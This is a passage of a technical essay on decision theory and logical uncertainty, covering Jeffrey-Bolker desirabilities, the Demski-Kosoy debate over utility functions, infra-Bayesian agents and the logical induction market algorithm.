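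### What preferences leave open

The farmer's desirabilities determine the probability of a flood, but the farmer's preferences do not determine a single set of desirabilities. The table shows two sets of numbers, with desirabilities now measured from the average summer, which has a desirability of 0.

| Event | Probability (first set) | Desirability (first set) | Probability (second set) | Desirability (second set) |
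|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine summer | 0.5 | 3 | 0.65 | 2.3 |
| Wet summer | 0.3 | −1 | 0.27 | −1.1 |
| Flood | 0.2 | −6 | 0.08 | −15 |

Both sets obey the averaging rule and rank every combination of these events in the same order. An event with desirability U in the first set has desirability U/(1 + 0.1U) in the second, and this formula preserves the order as long as every U is above −10. Someone who knew only how the farmer ranked these events could not tell whether the farmer's probability for a flood was 0.2 or 0.08.

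Bolker's uniqueness theorem describes all such alternatives. As Broome explains, they disappear if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. Savage's theory always yields a single set of probabilities, because it uses preferences between artificial bets. Jeffrey thought avoiding such bets was his theory's main advantage, but without them, preferences may reveal less about the agent's probabilities.

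Another difficulty arises when an act is evidence about something it does not cause. Suppose you and your twin must each act nice or nasty. You get 5 if both of you are nice, 1 if both are nasty, 7 if only you are nasty and 0 if only you are nice. If you are 90% sure that your twin will do whatever you do, "I act nice" has a desirability of 4.5 and "I act nasty" has 1.6. But your act does not influence your twin's, and you get more by being nasty whatever your twin does. Broome concludes that choosing by desirability is a mistake here, but that the theory correctly measures how good each event would be as news. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* separates the framework from the decision rule, so an agent can store Jeffrey-Bolker numbers and still choose by causal effects.

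### Demski's argument

A utility function may still exist. *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2022) points out that, mathematical details aside, we can represent Jeffrey's events as sets of states and recover a utility for each state. We multiply each event's probability by its desirability, then take the derivative of the product with respect to probability. But an agent may have no way to compute this function.

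In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski builds his argument on the possibility that an agent can have expected utilities without a utility function. He attacks a view he calls *reductive utility*, which combines three claims: worlds are complete physical configurations of the universe, preferences are a function from worlds to numbers, and a computer program can calculate that function to any desired accuracy.

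Demski objects that this view starts from the universe instead of the agent. If an agent cares about beauty and the universe consists of quarks, its utility function must include a way to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. An agent that values events can think about beauty directly, and can start thinking about quarks too when it learns about them.

His other objection is that a computable function of worlds cannot represent some preferences that seem reasonable. Suppose an agent's utility is 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. We can write a world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and a 0 on every other day. Suppose some program could calculate the utility of any world to within 1. It would have to print a number close to −10 for the string of all zeros after reading only finitely many digits, say the first n. A string whose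 only 1 comes after position n has the same first n digits, so the program would print the same number for it. But the utility of that world is 10, so no such program exists.

The argument applies to any computable utility function. The program must stop after reading finitely many digits, so the remaining digits can change the answer only slightly, which means the function must be continuous. A defender of reductive utility could welcome this restriction because it excludes paradoxical preferences, but Demski thinks the preference about the button may be legitimate.

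An agent that values events has no difficulty with the button, at least in a simple case. Suppose it gives "never" a probability of 0.1 and a first press on day t a probability of 0.9 × 2⁻ᵗ. After n days without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button is

p = 0.9 × 2⁻ⁿ / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2⁻ⁿ),

and its expected utility is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. This is 8 at the start, about 0.6 after three days and about −9.8 after ten. The numbers also obey the averaging rule. On the first day, for example, the agent has a 0.45 chance of pressing, which is worth 10, and a 0.55 chance of not pressing, which is worth about 6.4, and the average is 8. The agent can do all these calculations even though no program can compute the utility of every world.

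The example shows that expected utilities can be computable when the utility function is not, but it doesn't show how to act well on such preferences. This agent would press the button immediately, as Demski notes, because pressing is worth 10. But suppose a press on day t is worth 10 − 1/t. Pressing a day later is then always worth slightly more, so no day is the best one to press, and an agent that always waits ends up with −10.

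Demski's preferred version of the theory uses logical induction. The agent may revise its expected utilities in any way that others cannot easily exploit, and utility is a *logically uncertain variable*, a number that a mathematical definition fixes but that the agent may not have worked out. He concedes that such an agent could put off pressing forever while still believing that it would eventually press. Its belief would be coherent but false, and Demski counts this as an alignment problem he has not solved.

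He also concedes that he presented a false dichotomy for illustration. An agent can attach beliefs to events, attach utilities to events, or have preferences that correspond to an uncomputable function of worlds. These ideas are separate, so someone could accept the first two and still doubt that anybody needs the third.

### Kosoy's reply

In a review of Demski's essay, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, agrees that a utility function over physical configurations is a problem, because an agent would have to redefine its goals whenever its understanding of physics improved. But she finds the case for the Jeffrey-Bolker theory weak.

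Her main counterexample changes the probabilities in the button example. Suppose someone chooses a computer program at random by tossing a fair coin for each binary digit, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. Anyone can find out what happens on a given day by running the program for that many steps. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, known as *Chaitin's constant* or Ω, and no program can compute Ω to arbitrary accuracy. The expected utility at the start is 20Ω − 10, so it is also uncomputable.

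We can approach Ω from below by running more programs for longer. But we can't tell in general how close we are, since a program that has run for a billion steps may still halt. If we could calculate Ω to any desired accuracy, we could work out which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can do that.

The agent can still find computable expectations that are coherent by de Finetti's standard, which allows any probability from Ω to 1 for "the button is pressed eventually". An agent that chooses 1 can stay at 1 however many days pass without a press, and no finite set of bets guarantees it a loss. But it will keep expecting 10 from a program that has probably stalled permanently. Coherence is too weak a standard here, so the agent also needs some assurance that its estimates are good.

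Kosoy's other main objection is that Demski provides no such assurance. A complete theory would specify the language in which the agent forms its events and how it revises their desirabilities after an observation, and would include a proof that such an agent performs well. Demski expects logical induction to fill these gaps, but Kosoy says Demski has not shown that it does.

She also questions the search for greater generality. Theorists do not yet fully understand rational agents with computable utility functions, and she would rather study that simpler case first. She does not think we must abandon utility functions to solve the problem of changing physics, and her own solution, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, keeps them. She acknowledges that this solution has a drawback, the *monotonicity principle*, under which, roughly, an agent cannot regard running any additional computation as bad.

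Demski's example shows that an agent can sometimes compute its expected utilities without being able to compute a utility function, and Kosoy's shows that valuing events does not guarantee that it can. It is still an open question how often an agent can compute the expectations it needs when it cannot compute its utility function. Kosoy's request for a language, an update rule and a proof of good performance matters more for anyone who wants to build an agent, and Demski's essay does not meet it.

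### A worst case instead of an average

Infra-Bayesianism, the wider theory behind Kosoy's proposal, keeps the utility function but gives up the single probability distribution. Diffractor's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presented it in 2020 as joint work with Kosoy. The theory addresses the problem that an agent cannot expect any of its hypotheses to describe the world completely, because the agent is itself part of the world, which may also contain other agents just as complicated.

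An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. For each *policy*, or plan of action, it gives a credal set C(π) of distributions over what might happen, and the agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

min E_P[utility], taken over all P in C(π).

This minimum is the policy's lower expectation. If the utility function is about people or farms, a hypothesis can describe those without specifying the physics.

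An agent that learns by conditioning every distribution in its set can end up abandoning a good plan. Suppose a farmer knows that a fine summer has probability 1/3 but has no idea how the other 2/3 divides between a wet summer and a flood. Insurance pays 1 in a flood. If there is no flood, the farmer may choose a ticket that pays 1 in a fine summer or one that pays 1 in a wet summer. Beforehand, planning to take the wet ticket guarantees an expectation of 2/3, since the farmer is paid in either a flood or a wet summer. Planning to take the fine ticket guarantees only 1/3.

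The farmer then learns that there was no flood. After conditioning on this, the probability of a fine summer could be as low as 1/3 and that of a wet summer as low as 0, so the fine ticket now looks better. The farmer abandons the plan even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

The infra-Bayesian update avoids this reversal by recording what each distribution implied about the case that did not occur. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) represents a belief as a set of pairs (λμ, b), where μ is a distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is a fixed amount of value. Under each pair, a quantity f has value λE_μ[f] + b, and the agent uses the lowest of these values. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent removes their probability from λμ and adds to b what they contributed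 to expected utility.

If q is the probability of a wet summer, the ruled-out flood adds 2/3 − q to the value of each ticket. The wet ticket is worth q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3, whatever q is. The fine ticket is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − q) = 1 − q, which could be as low as 1/3, so the farmer keeps to the plan. The update uses the value of possibilities that did not happen, so the agent needs its utility function to revise its beliefs as well as to choose. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy acknowledged that an equivalent rule had appeared in earlier work.

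### What the newest results establish

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two options. In one experiment, one option gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the option that gave rewards more often also occasionally gave a penalty of 1,000. The researchers measured *regret*, which is how far an agent falls short of the best policy for the true world.

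When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6. An ordinary Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well, but one that believed only 1% of worlds were risky had a median regret of about 610. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution therefore protected it against a very bad prior, but led to much higher regret when risky worlds were rare.

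The agent also did well at a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1 behind. The agent left the $1 whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. But the researchers had told it the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, prove a more general result about learning. In each round, the learner chooses an option, and an adversary chooses any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that option. The learner does not know which hypothesis is true. Its regret is how far its reward falls short of the best average reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee.

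For one family of problems, Kosoy and Pathak give an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the problem size and the number of rounds, T. Its total regret grows roughly as √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the average regret per round. Apart from logarithmic factors, no learner can do better in the worst case. The algorithm keeps a region of plausible combinations of options and average outcomes. It chooses an option that looks good even under a pessimistic view of the outcomes, with a penalty for outcomes far from that region. When the observed averages do not fit the region, the algorithm enlarges it.

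The family is narrow because options and outcomes must lie in balls, the reward must be linear, and each hypothesis must consist of linear equations with a further technical condition. Replacing the ball of outcomes with a *simplex*, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, makes the problem NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would also give efficient algorithms for many problems that computer scientists believe have none. Learning can be hard even when the best option for a known hypothesis is easy to find.

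Even so, Kosoy and Pathak, unlike Demski, define a precise class of problems and give an algorithm with a bound on its regret. They do not show that an agent must have a utility function over complete worlds, because their reward depends only on the chosen option and the observed outcome. Their hypotheses also fit the expectations-first view. Each one restricts only the average outcome of every option, so the learner never needs to find out the full distribution.

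## Why is it hard to hold probabilities over mathematical facts?

Someone who has never computed the 87,653rd digit of pi would probably give about a one in ten chance that it is a 7, even though nothing about the digit is random. This is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with ordinary uncertainty using the example of a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of the computer's output because its input depends on a coin toss we did not see, and more thinking won't help. But if we know the input and just haven't had time to work through the program, our uncertainty is logical, and we can resolve it by thinking alone.

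Mathematicians often reason with such uncertainty. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of a very large number N. Before anyone tests N for divisors, its chance of being prime is about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10¹⁰⁰. Someone who notices that the number is odd should raise the chance to about 1 in 115, and then to about 1 in 77 on finding that 3 does not divide it. These revisions come from arithmetic alone. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a practical case where a program can read an unfamiliar program's code and has to assign some degree of confidence to what that code will do before any proof is available.

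### Every provable statement must have probability 1

In ordinary probability theory, if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. A long but finite calculation proves this, and a provable statement follows from any premise, including 1 + 1 = 2. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure that the digit is 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. The same argument gives probability 1 to everything provable and probability 0 to everything refutable. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*.

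De Finetti's betting argument leads to the same conclusion. Suppose an agent charges 10p for a ticket that pays £1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has computed that it is a 7 buys the ticket and collects £1. The digit is 7 in every possible world, so the agent has suffered a sure loss of 90p. The bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that the agent does not, whereas a trader exploiting a farmer's prices for the weather has to find two that conflict.

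Starting from expectations instead of probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. The digit is 7 in every possible world, so the only coherent expectation is 7, even though an agent with no idea about the digit might sensibly estimate it at 4.5, the average of 0 to 9.

### Distributions over complete theories

Those who start from probabilities need possible worlds, and for mathematics the natural candidates are *complete consistent theories*. Such a theory contains either the sentence or its negation for every sentence of some formal language, without contradicting itself. The logician Haim Gaifman developed this approach in 1964. Yuan credits him with a theorem, similar to de Finetti's theorem about weights, that probabilities for sentences are coherent if and only if they come from a distribution over *models*, which are mathematical structures that make the axioms true. Each model makes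 every sentence true or false, so it determines one complete theory.

An agent that is certain of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can still be unsure about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. If the axioms are consistent, the statement that they are consistent is one such sentence. A probability distribution over models, the structures in which the axioms hold, can represent this uncertainty. But it can't represent doubt about any given digit of pi, because all the models agree on that digit.

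Even so, such a distribution might serve as the ideal that a limited reasoner works towards. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) constructs one by drawing sentences at random from a simple grammar that makes short sentences more likely. The process continues forever and throws out any sentence that contradicts those already kept. A sentence's probability is the chance that it is ever kept. A provable sentence can never contradict the others, so it is eventually kept with probability 1. A refutable sentence contradicts itself and has probability 0. If neither A nor its negation follows from the sentences kept so far, whichever is drawn first excludes the other.

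One might also want an agent to learn general laws from examples. *Gaifman's condition* requires the probability that every number has property F to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. It plays much the same role for sentences as countable additivity does for events.

Suppose an agent gives the general law a probability of 0.1, and its probability that the first n cases all hold falls towards 0.1 as n grows. After seeing a run of successes that it had given a probability of 0.2, it believes the law with probability 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. After a longer run with a probability of 0.101, it is 99% sure. But if no run of successes had a probability below 0.2, the agent's confidence could never rise above 0.5.

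In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) show exactly when such learning is possible. Roughly, a model is *separating* if every general law that fails in it has a counterexample the language can name. An agent can become sure of every general law that holds in some separating model if and only if its probabilities meet Gaifman's condition and are above zero for every sentence that is true in some separating model. Hutter and colleagues prove that such probabilities exist for any language with a countable vocabulary. One can construct them by choosing a separating model for each such sentence and dividing the agent's confidence among the chosen models so that each gets a positive share.

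### Why no program can calculate the probabilities

Proving that a distribution exists is different from finding its values. Suppose a program could calculate, to any accuracy, coherent probabilities that assign 1 to everything Peano arithmetic proves. We could then write a second program, Q, that calculates the probability of the sentence "Q prints 1" to within 0.1. (A standard programming trick lets Q refer to its own code.) Q then prints 0 if the result is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

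Q always finishes, so Peano arithmetic can prove what it prints. If Q prints 1, the sentence is provable and has probability 1. The calculated figure must then have been at least 0.9, so Q would have printed 0. If Q prints 0, the sentence is refutable and has probability 0. The figure must then have been at most 0.1, so Q would have printed 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no program can calculate coherent probabilities for arithmetic.

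A program can still approach some of these distributions, as with Chaitin's constant, though it can never determine how close it is. Demski gives such a method for his own prior. To estimate the probability of A, the program draws sentences until A or its negation appears, searches for contradictions for a limited time, and discards any sentence that produces one. It repeats this many times, searching longer each time. The fraction of runs that end in A converges to the right probability because a long enough search finds any contradiction. But no general method can confirm that a set of sentences is consistent, so at any point the program may be counting runs with contradictions it has not yet found.

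If the probabilities must also satisfy Gaifman's condition, no program can even approximate them in the limit. When a law about all the whole numbers is true and a calculation can check each case, every case is provable. The first n cases together therefore have probability 1 for every n, and by Gaifman's condition the law has probability 1 too, whether or not anyone can prove it. Repeating the argument for sentences with more layers of "every" and "some" makes the agent certain of every truth of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of its true sentences, and a program that approached those truths in the limit would provide such a formula. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the distribution of Hutter and colleagues has no computable approximation.

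Will Sawin and Demski found in 2013 that even a much weaker goal causes problems. They consider a computable learner that eventually becomes sure of each true law of the form "every number ...", and whose probabilities are consistent in a few modest ways. Such a learner must end up giving very low probabilities to some true statements of the form "for every number there is another such that ...". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, released the result as *New report* (2014).

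A self-referential sentence shows how this can happen. Let S be the sentence "after every day there is a later day on which the learner gives S a probability below 0.01". Suppose S is false. Then from some day onwards, the learner's probability for S is always at least 0.01. A calculation can check this for each later day, so the learner becomes sure that it holds for all of them. But that would make S false, so the learner's probability for S must fall towards 0 and pass below 0.01, which contradicts the supposition. S is therefore true, yet the learner gives it a probability below 0.01 on infinitely many days.

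So any distribution for arithmetic must fall short of the ideal in some way. Demski's prior does not learn every true law from its examples, and no program can approach the distribution of Hutter and colleagues. For a machine, the first limitation is clearly preferable.

### Coherence for reasoners who have not finished

Requiring an agent to be coherent only in the limit of infinite thought places little restriction on what it believes today. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that will print a single number. Before the program finishes, an agent could be 100% sure that the number is 0 and also 100% sure that it is 1. It would still be coherent in the limit if it corrected itself once the program finished.

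In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a standard for agents that have not yet done the relevant calculation. The article addresses the complaint that the theory of personal probability requires someone betting on a remote digit of pi to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the agent knows. Under his standard, a statement must have probability 1 only if the agent knows it is true, and the probability that either of two statements is true must equal the sum of their probabilities only if the agent knows they exclude each other. An agent that has not computed the digit may then give "it is a 7" a probability of 0.1, and may revise that probability after doing the calculation.

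Gaifman made a related proposal in *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements* (2004). He requires an agent's probabilities to be coherent only over the limited set of sentences it is considering, and only with respect to the deductions it has the resources to make. As the agent proves more, its probabilities must respect more logical relations between those sentences.

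Both proposals permit unreasonable beliefs about pi as well as sensible ones. An agent that has proved nothing about the digit could give "it is a 7" a probability of 0.99 without breaking any of the relaxed rules. Garrabrant and colleagues object more generally that such schemes do not settle what an agent should believe about a relation it suspects but has not proved. Their alternative, logical induction, still tests beliefs by bets, but only against opponents whose strategies an efficient program can generate.

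Others have relaxed what counts as a possible world. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a version of Demski's prior, due to Sam Eisenstat, that rejects a new sentence only if it breaks the rules for "and", "or" and "not", which a program can check in finite time. The resulting beliefs still converge to a coherent distribution, and nobody can keep pushing them up and down forever by choosing which theorems to reveal. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) divides confidence among an exhaustive list of logical possibilities and lets equivalent sentences have different probabilities, so the agent doesn't have to be logically omniscient. But the distribution is still impractical to store, because the storage it needs grows faster than exponentially as sentences nest more layers of "every" and "some".

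### Two formulas for one expectation

Coherent probabilities determine the expectation of every bounded quantity, but incoherent ones may not.

Suppose two enormous numbers have each passed a few tests for being prime, and let X be the fraction of them that are prime. X is 0, 1/2 or 1. The agent has considered four statements about X at different times and never compared its answers.

| Statement | Agent's price for a £1 ticket |
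|---|---|
| X = 1/2 | £0.40 |
| X = 1 | £0.40 |
| X is above 0 | £0.60 |
| X is above 1/2 | £0.40 |

The usual weighted sum gives X an expectation of 1/2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.6. Another formula averages the probabilities that X passes each threshold:

E(X) = [P(X above 0) + P(X above 1/2)] / 2.

This formula is also correct for any coherent agent. X passes neither threshold if it is 0, one if it is 1/2, and both if it is 1, so the fraction of thresholds passed always equals X. But with this agent's prices, the formula gives (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5.

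The disagreement comes from a mistake that a trader can exploit. X is above 0 exactly when it is 1/2 or 1. The trader sells the agent the tickets on "X = 1/2" and "X = 1" for a total of 80p, and buys from it the ticket on "X is above 0" for 60p. If X is 0, no ticket pays. If X is 1/2 or 1, the trader pays the agent £1 on one ticket and collects £1 on another. The trader keeps the 20p difference in every case.

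So the agent's probabilities don't determine a single expectation for X. We could replace its prices with the nearest coherent set, as measured by de Finetti's squared penalty, but the resulting expectation depends on how the agent's beliefs are phrased. If we list "X = 1" and "X is above 1/2" separately, the expectation is 0.52. These are the same statement in different words, and if we list it only once, the expectation is 0.5.

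A theorist who starts from probabilities must therefore stipulate a formula for the expectation of X. This is acceptable if the agent's prices are becoming coherent, because the formulas then converge on the same answer. Alternatively, the agent can hold its expectation of X as a separate belief, say 0.55, and revise it directly when it learns something relevant. The agent then has a definite estimate, which it can use and compare with the truth without first sorting out its other beliefs. It can still be incoherent, however. A trader can combine half a ticket on "X = 1/2" with a whole ticket on "X = 1" to match X exactly, sell that combination to the agent for 60p, and buy a claim to X from it for 55p, making a certain profit of 5p.

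### One count or a thousand primes

The choice between starting from expectations and starting from probabilities matters more when the quantity being estimated summarises many facts. An agent that gives each of the 1,000 whole numbers after 10¹⁰⁰ about a 1 in 230 chance of being prime expects about 4.3 primes among them. A joint distribution over which of these numbers are prime has to cover more than 10³⁰⁰ combinations. A coherent distribution gives probability 1 to the true combination and 0 to all the others, so an agent that had it would know which numbers are prime.

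The numbers are not independent, so an agent would be wrong to treat them that way to avoid the long list. Two neighbouring numbers of this size cannot both be prime, because one of them is even. The estimate of 4.3 holds anyway, because expectations add even when the numbers are dependent. If the agent takes into account that no even number of this size is prime, 500 of the probabilities fall to 0 and the other 500 double to about 1 in 115, so their sum is still about 4.3.

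By de Finetti's standard, the estimate of 4.3 is as incoherent as the probability of 1 in 230, because the only coherent price is the exact count. The estimate also does not identify any primes or, on its own, determine how likely the interval is to contain none.

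## Does logical induction hold probabilities or expectations?

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a method for pricing mathematical sentences while the search for proofs continues. Each day the agent has a finite list of sentences and their prices, and any sentence not on the list has a price of 0. The price is what the agent would pay or charge for a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. In de Finetti's terms, it is the prevision of an indicator. The agent doesn't store a distribution over possible worlds, and it calculates estimates of other quantities, such as the number of primes in an interval, from the sentence prices instead of storing them separately.

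### The market and its traders

A theorem prover supplies the market with a growing set of proved sentences. For Peano arithmetic, the set on day n might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The aim is to assign sentences good prices long before the theorem prover proves them.

A *trader* is a program that issues orders every day. Each order is a formula that turns the prices so far, including that day's, into a number of shares to buy or sell. The formula must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price cannot make the order jump. A trader is *efficient* if the time it takes to produce its orders for day n grows only polynomially with n.

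A share in an unproved sentence has no settled value, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every *plausible* world. A plausible world is any assignment of true and false to the sentences that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems proved so far true. Many plausible worlds contain mathematical falsehoods that the theorem prover has not yet refuted. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed level in any plausible world on any day, but can rise without limit. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

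Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the theorem prover proves the sentence, the trader's possible losses stop growing and it gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody can ever settle. If it buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, it spends $5. Once the theorem prover proves "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither A nor B can be proved.

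This standard is much weaker than de Finetti's. A logical inductor can make many mistakes, such as selling a ticket on an uncomputed digit of pi too cheaply, as long as no efficient method can keep finding such mistakes and profiting from them at limited risk.

### How the algorithm finds prices

The algorithm has to set prices based on the traders' orders, which depend on the prices. Consider a single trader that would buy 6 − 10p shares in a sentence at a price of p dollars, where a negative number means a sale. At 60 cents it does not trade, so it cannot gain anything.

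With many sentences, we can adjust all the prices at once. We raise the price of each sentence the trader would buy by the number of shares it would buy, lower the price of each one it would sell by the number it would sell, and keep every price between 0 and 1. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it gains nothing in any world. The algorithm searches lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to these prices that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Over all days, the gains add up to less than $1.

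To protect the market against every efficient trader, the algorithm combines them all into one. It lists every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit and adds one trader from the list each day. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could push the trader's losses past that budget in a plausible world. A successful trader might need a budget of any size, so the combined trader includes a copy of each trader for every whole number of dollars. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so all the copies together can lose at most $2.

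If some efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to exploit it too. The mixture would then make unlimited gains, because the other copies could lose at most $2 in total. But the algorithm sets the prices so that the mixture gains less than $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

Continuity also prevents paradoxes in the market. Take the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 80 cents and sell otherwise, it would trade at every price. A continuous order that changes from buying to selling must be zero at some price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such sentences converge to 80 cents. The prices end up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side they will fall on.

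### What holds in the limit, and what holds sooner

The price of every sentence converges. If it kept moving below 40 cents and back above 50, a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high, without ever holding more than one share. The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning that they give probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence, and define a probability distribution over all the consistent ways to complete the theory. So logical induction does contain a distribution over worlds, but it follows from the criterion, and the agent would need infinite time to reach it.

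The method for approximating Demski's prior also reaches coherence in the limit. Logical induction adds a guarantee that prices become reasonable across a series of sentences before the sentences are proved. If an efficient program lists theorems that are easy to state but take longer and longer to prove, the market's price for the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, however slow the proofs are.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although there is no general proof that it does. Once n is large enough, the market on day n prices "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" close to $1. Even if the market can't predict which of the three the output will be, its prices for them still add up to nearly $1. Similarly, if exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven prices eventually add up to about $3, even while the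 individual prices change as the market learns more. For any fixed margin, each sum misses its target by more than that margin only finitely many times.

However, a logical inductor's prices do not approach $1 for every true general law. For any computable function f, the market's price on day n for "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to $1. But its price for the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1, because the axioms neither prove nor refute it. So a logical inductor does not satisfy Gaifman's condition, and no computable method with its other properties could.

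On any particular day, the prices can be absurd. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market that by day 17 has not learned how "and" works for two sentences A and B, and prices "A and B" at 12 cents but B alone at 1 cent. Dividing the first price by the second gives A a "conditional probability" of 1,200 percent given B. They cap such ratios at 1, and prove that the capped prices given B form a logical inductor for the theory with B added as an axiom. The conditional prices are therefore as trustworthy as the ordinary ones in the long run, but this result doesn't make them any more trustworthy on day 17.

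A logical inductor still satisfies the criterion after any change to its prices on finitely many days. For example, we could set every price on day 23 to zero and leave the other days alone. The criterion alone therefore guarantees nothing about the prices on any given day.

### Building an expectation from thresholds

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce expectations only after completing the theory of prices. They define a *logically uncertain variable* as a formula that the formal theory proves is true of exactly one number. Examples are the output of a known program on input 7, and the number that is 1 if there are infinitely many twin primes and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, the 2016 construction considers only variables between 0 and 1. Demski later used a logically uncertain variable to represent utility.

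The obvious way to estimate such a variable X is to divide the range into intervals, multiply the lower end of each by the price of "X is in this interval", and add up the results. But a market that has not yet learned that X has only one value may give high prices to several intervals at once. Suppose it prices the four quarters of the range, from lowest to highest, at 10, 80, 90 and 90 cents. The sum is

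0 × 0.1 + 1/4 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.9 + 3/4 × 0.9 = 1.325,

which is an impossible estimate for a number that cannot exceed 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore average the prices of thresholds. With four thresholds, the formula is

E(X) = [P(X > 0) + P(X > 1/4) + P(X > 1/2) + P(X > 3/4)] / 4.

If the prices are 90, 70, 80 and 40 cents, the expectation is 0.7. These prices are incoherent too, since X cannot be more likely to exceed 1/2 than to exceed 1/4. But the expectation still lies between 0 and 1, because it is an average of numbers between 0 and 1. Incoherence is also why the two formulas for the fraction of primes in the previous section disagreed. The second of them was this averaging formula with two thresholds.

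On day n, the market uses n thresholds:

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n − 1)/n)].

The precision therefore improves a little every day, at a rate that Garrabrant and colleagues call fairly arbitrary. Eₙ(X) is also the price of a bundle containing 1/n of a share in each threshold sentence. The bundle pays X, rounded up to the next multiple of 1/n, so a trader can buy or sell something very close to a claim to X, although the market lists only sentences.

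As the days pass, the expectation of each variable converges to the variable's average value over all consistent worlds, weighted by the limiting distribution. Other familiar rules, such as linearity, hold approximately along a series of variables. Suppose an efficient program writes out variables Xₙ, Yₙ and Zₙ, and the theory proves that Zₙ = aₙXₙ + bₙYₙ for every n, where the coefficients are bounded and the market's traders can compute them from its prices. Then the difference between Eₙ(Zₙ) and aₙEₙ(Xₙ) + bₙEₙ(Yₙ) tends to zero. De Finetti required an agent's previsions to be additive at every moment, but here additivity can fail badly on any particular day.

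The link between expectation and probability is also approximate. On day 4, the market might price a sentence A at 50 cents. The expectation of A's indicator is the average of the market's prices for four sentences, each of which states that the indicator exceeds some threshold. All four are equivalent to A, but the market may still price them differently, say at 50, 40, 60 and 30 cents. The expectation is then 0.45, while the probability of A is 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such gaps tend to zero along any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write out. On the expectations-first view, the two numbers are equal by definition.

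A more general theorem covers sums of several variables with bounded coefficients. If such a sum lies between two limits in every consistent world, the market's expectation of it also lies between them, up to an error that tends to zero. We can apply the theorem, for example, to the fraction of primes among the 1,000 numbers after 10ⁿ. A computer can test n-digit numbers for primality in polynomial time, so an efficient trader can find the exact fraction by day n. The market's expectation must therefore approach the true fraction, because traders could eventually exploit a rough estimate based on the average density of primes.

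The market can't compute digits of pi in time when their positions grow too fast, so the best it can do is expect an average. If those digits have no pattern the market can use, its expectation for the nth one tends to 4.5, which de Finetti's standard would rule out.

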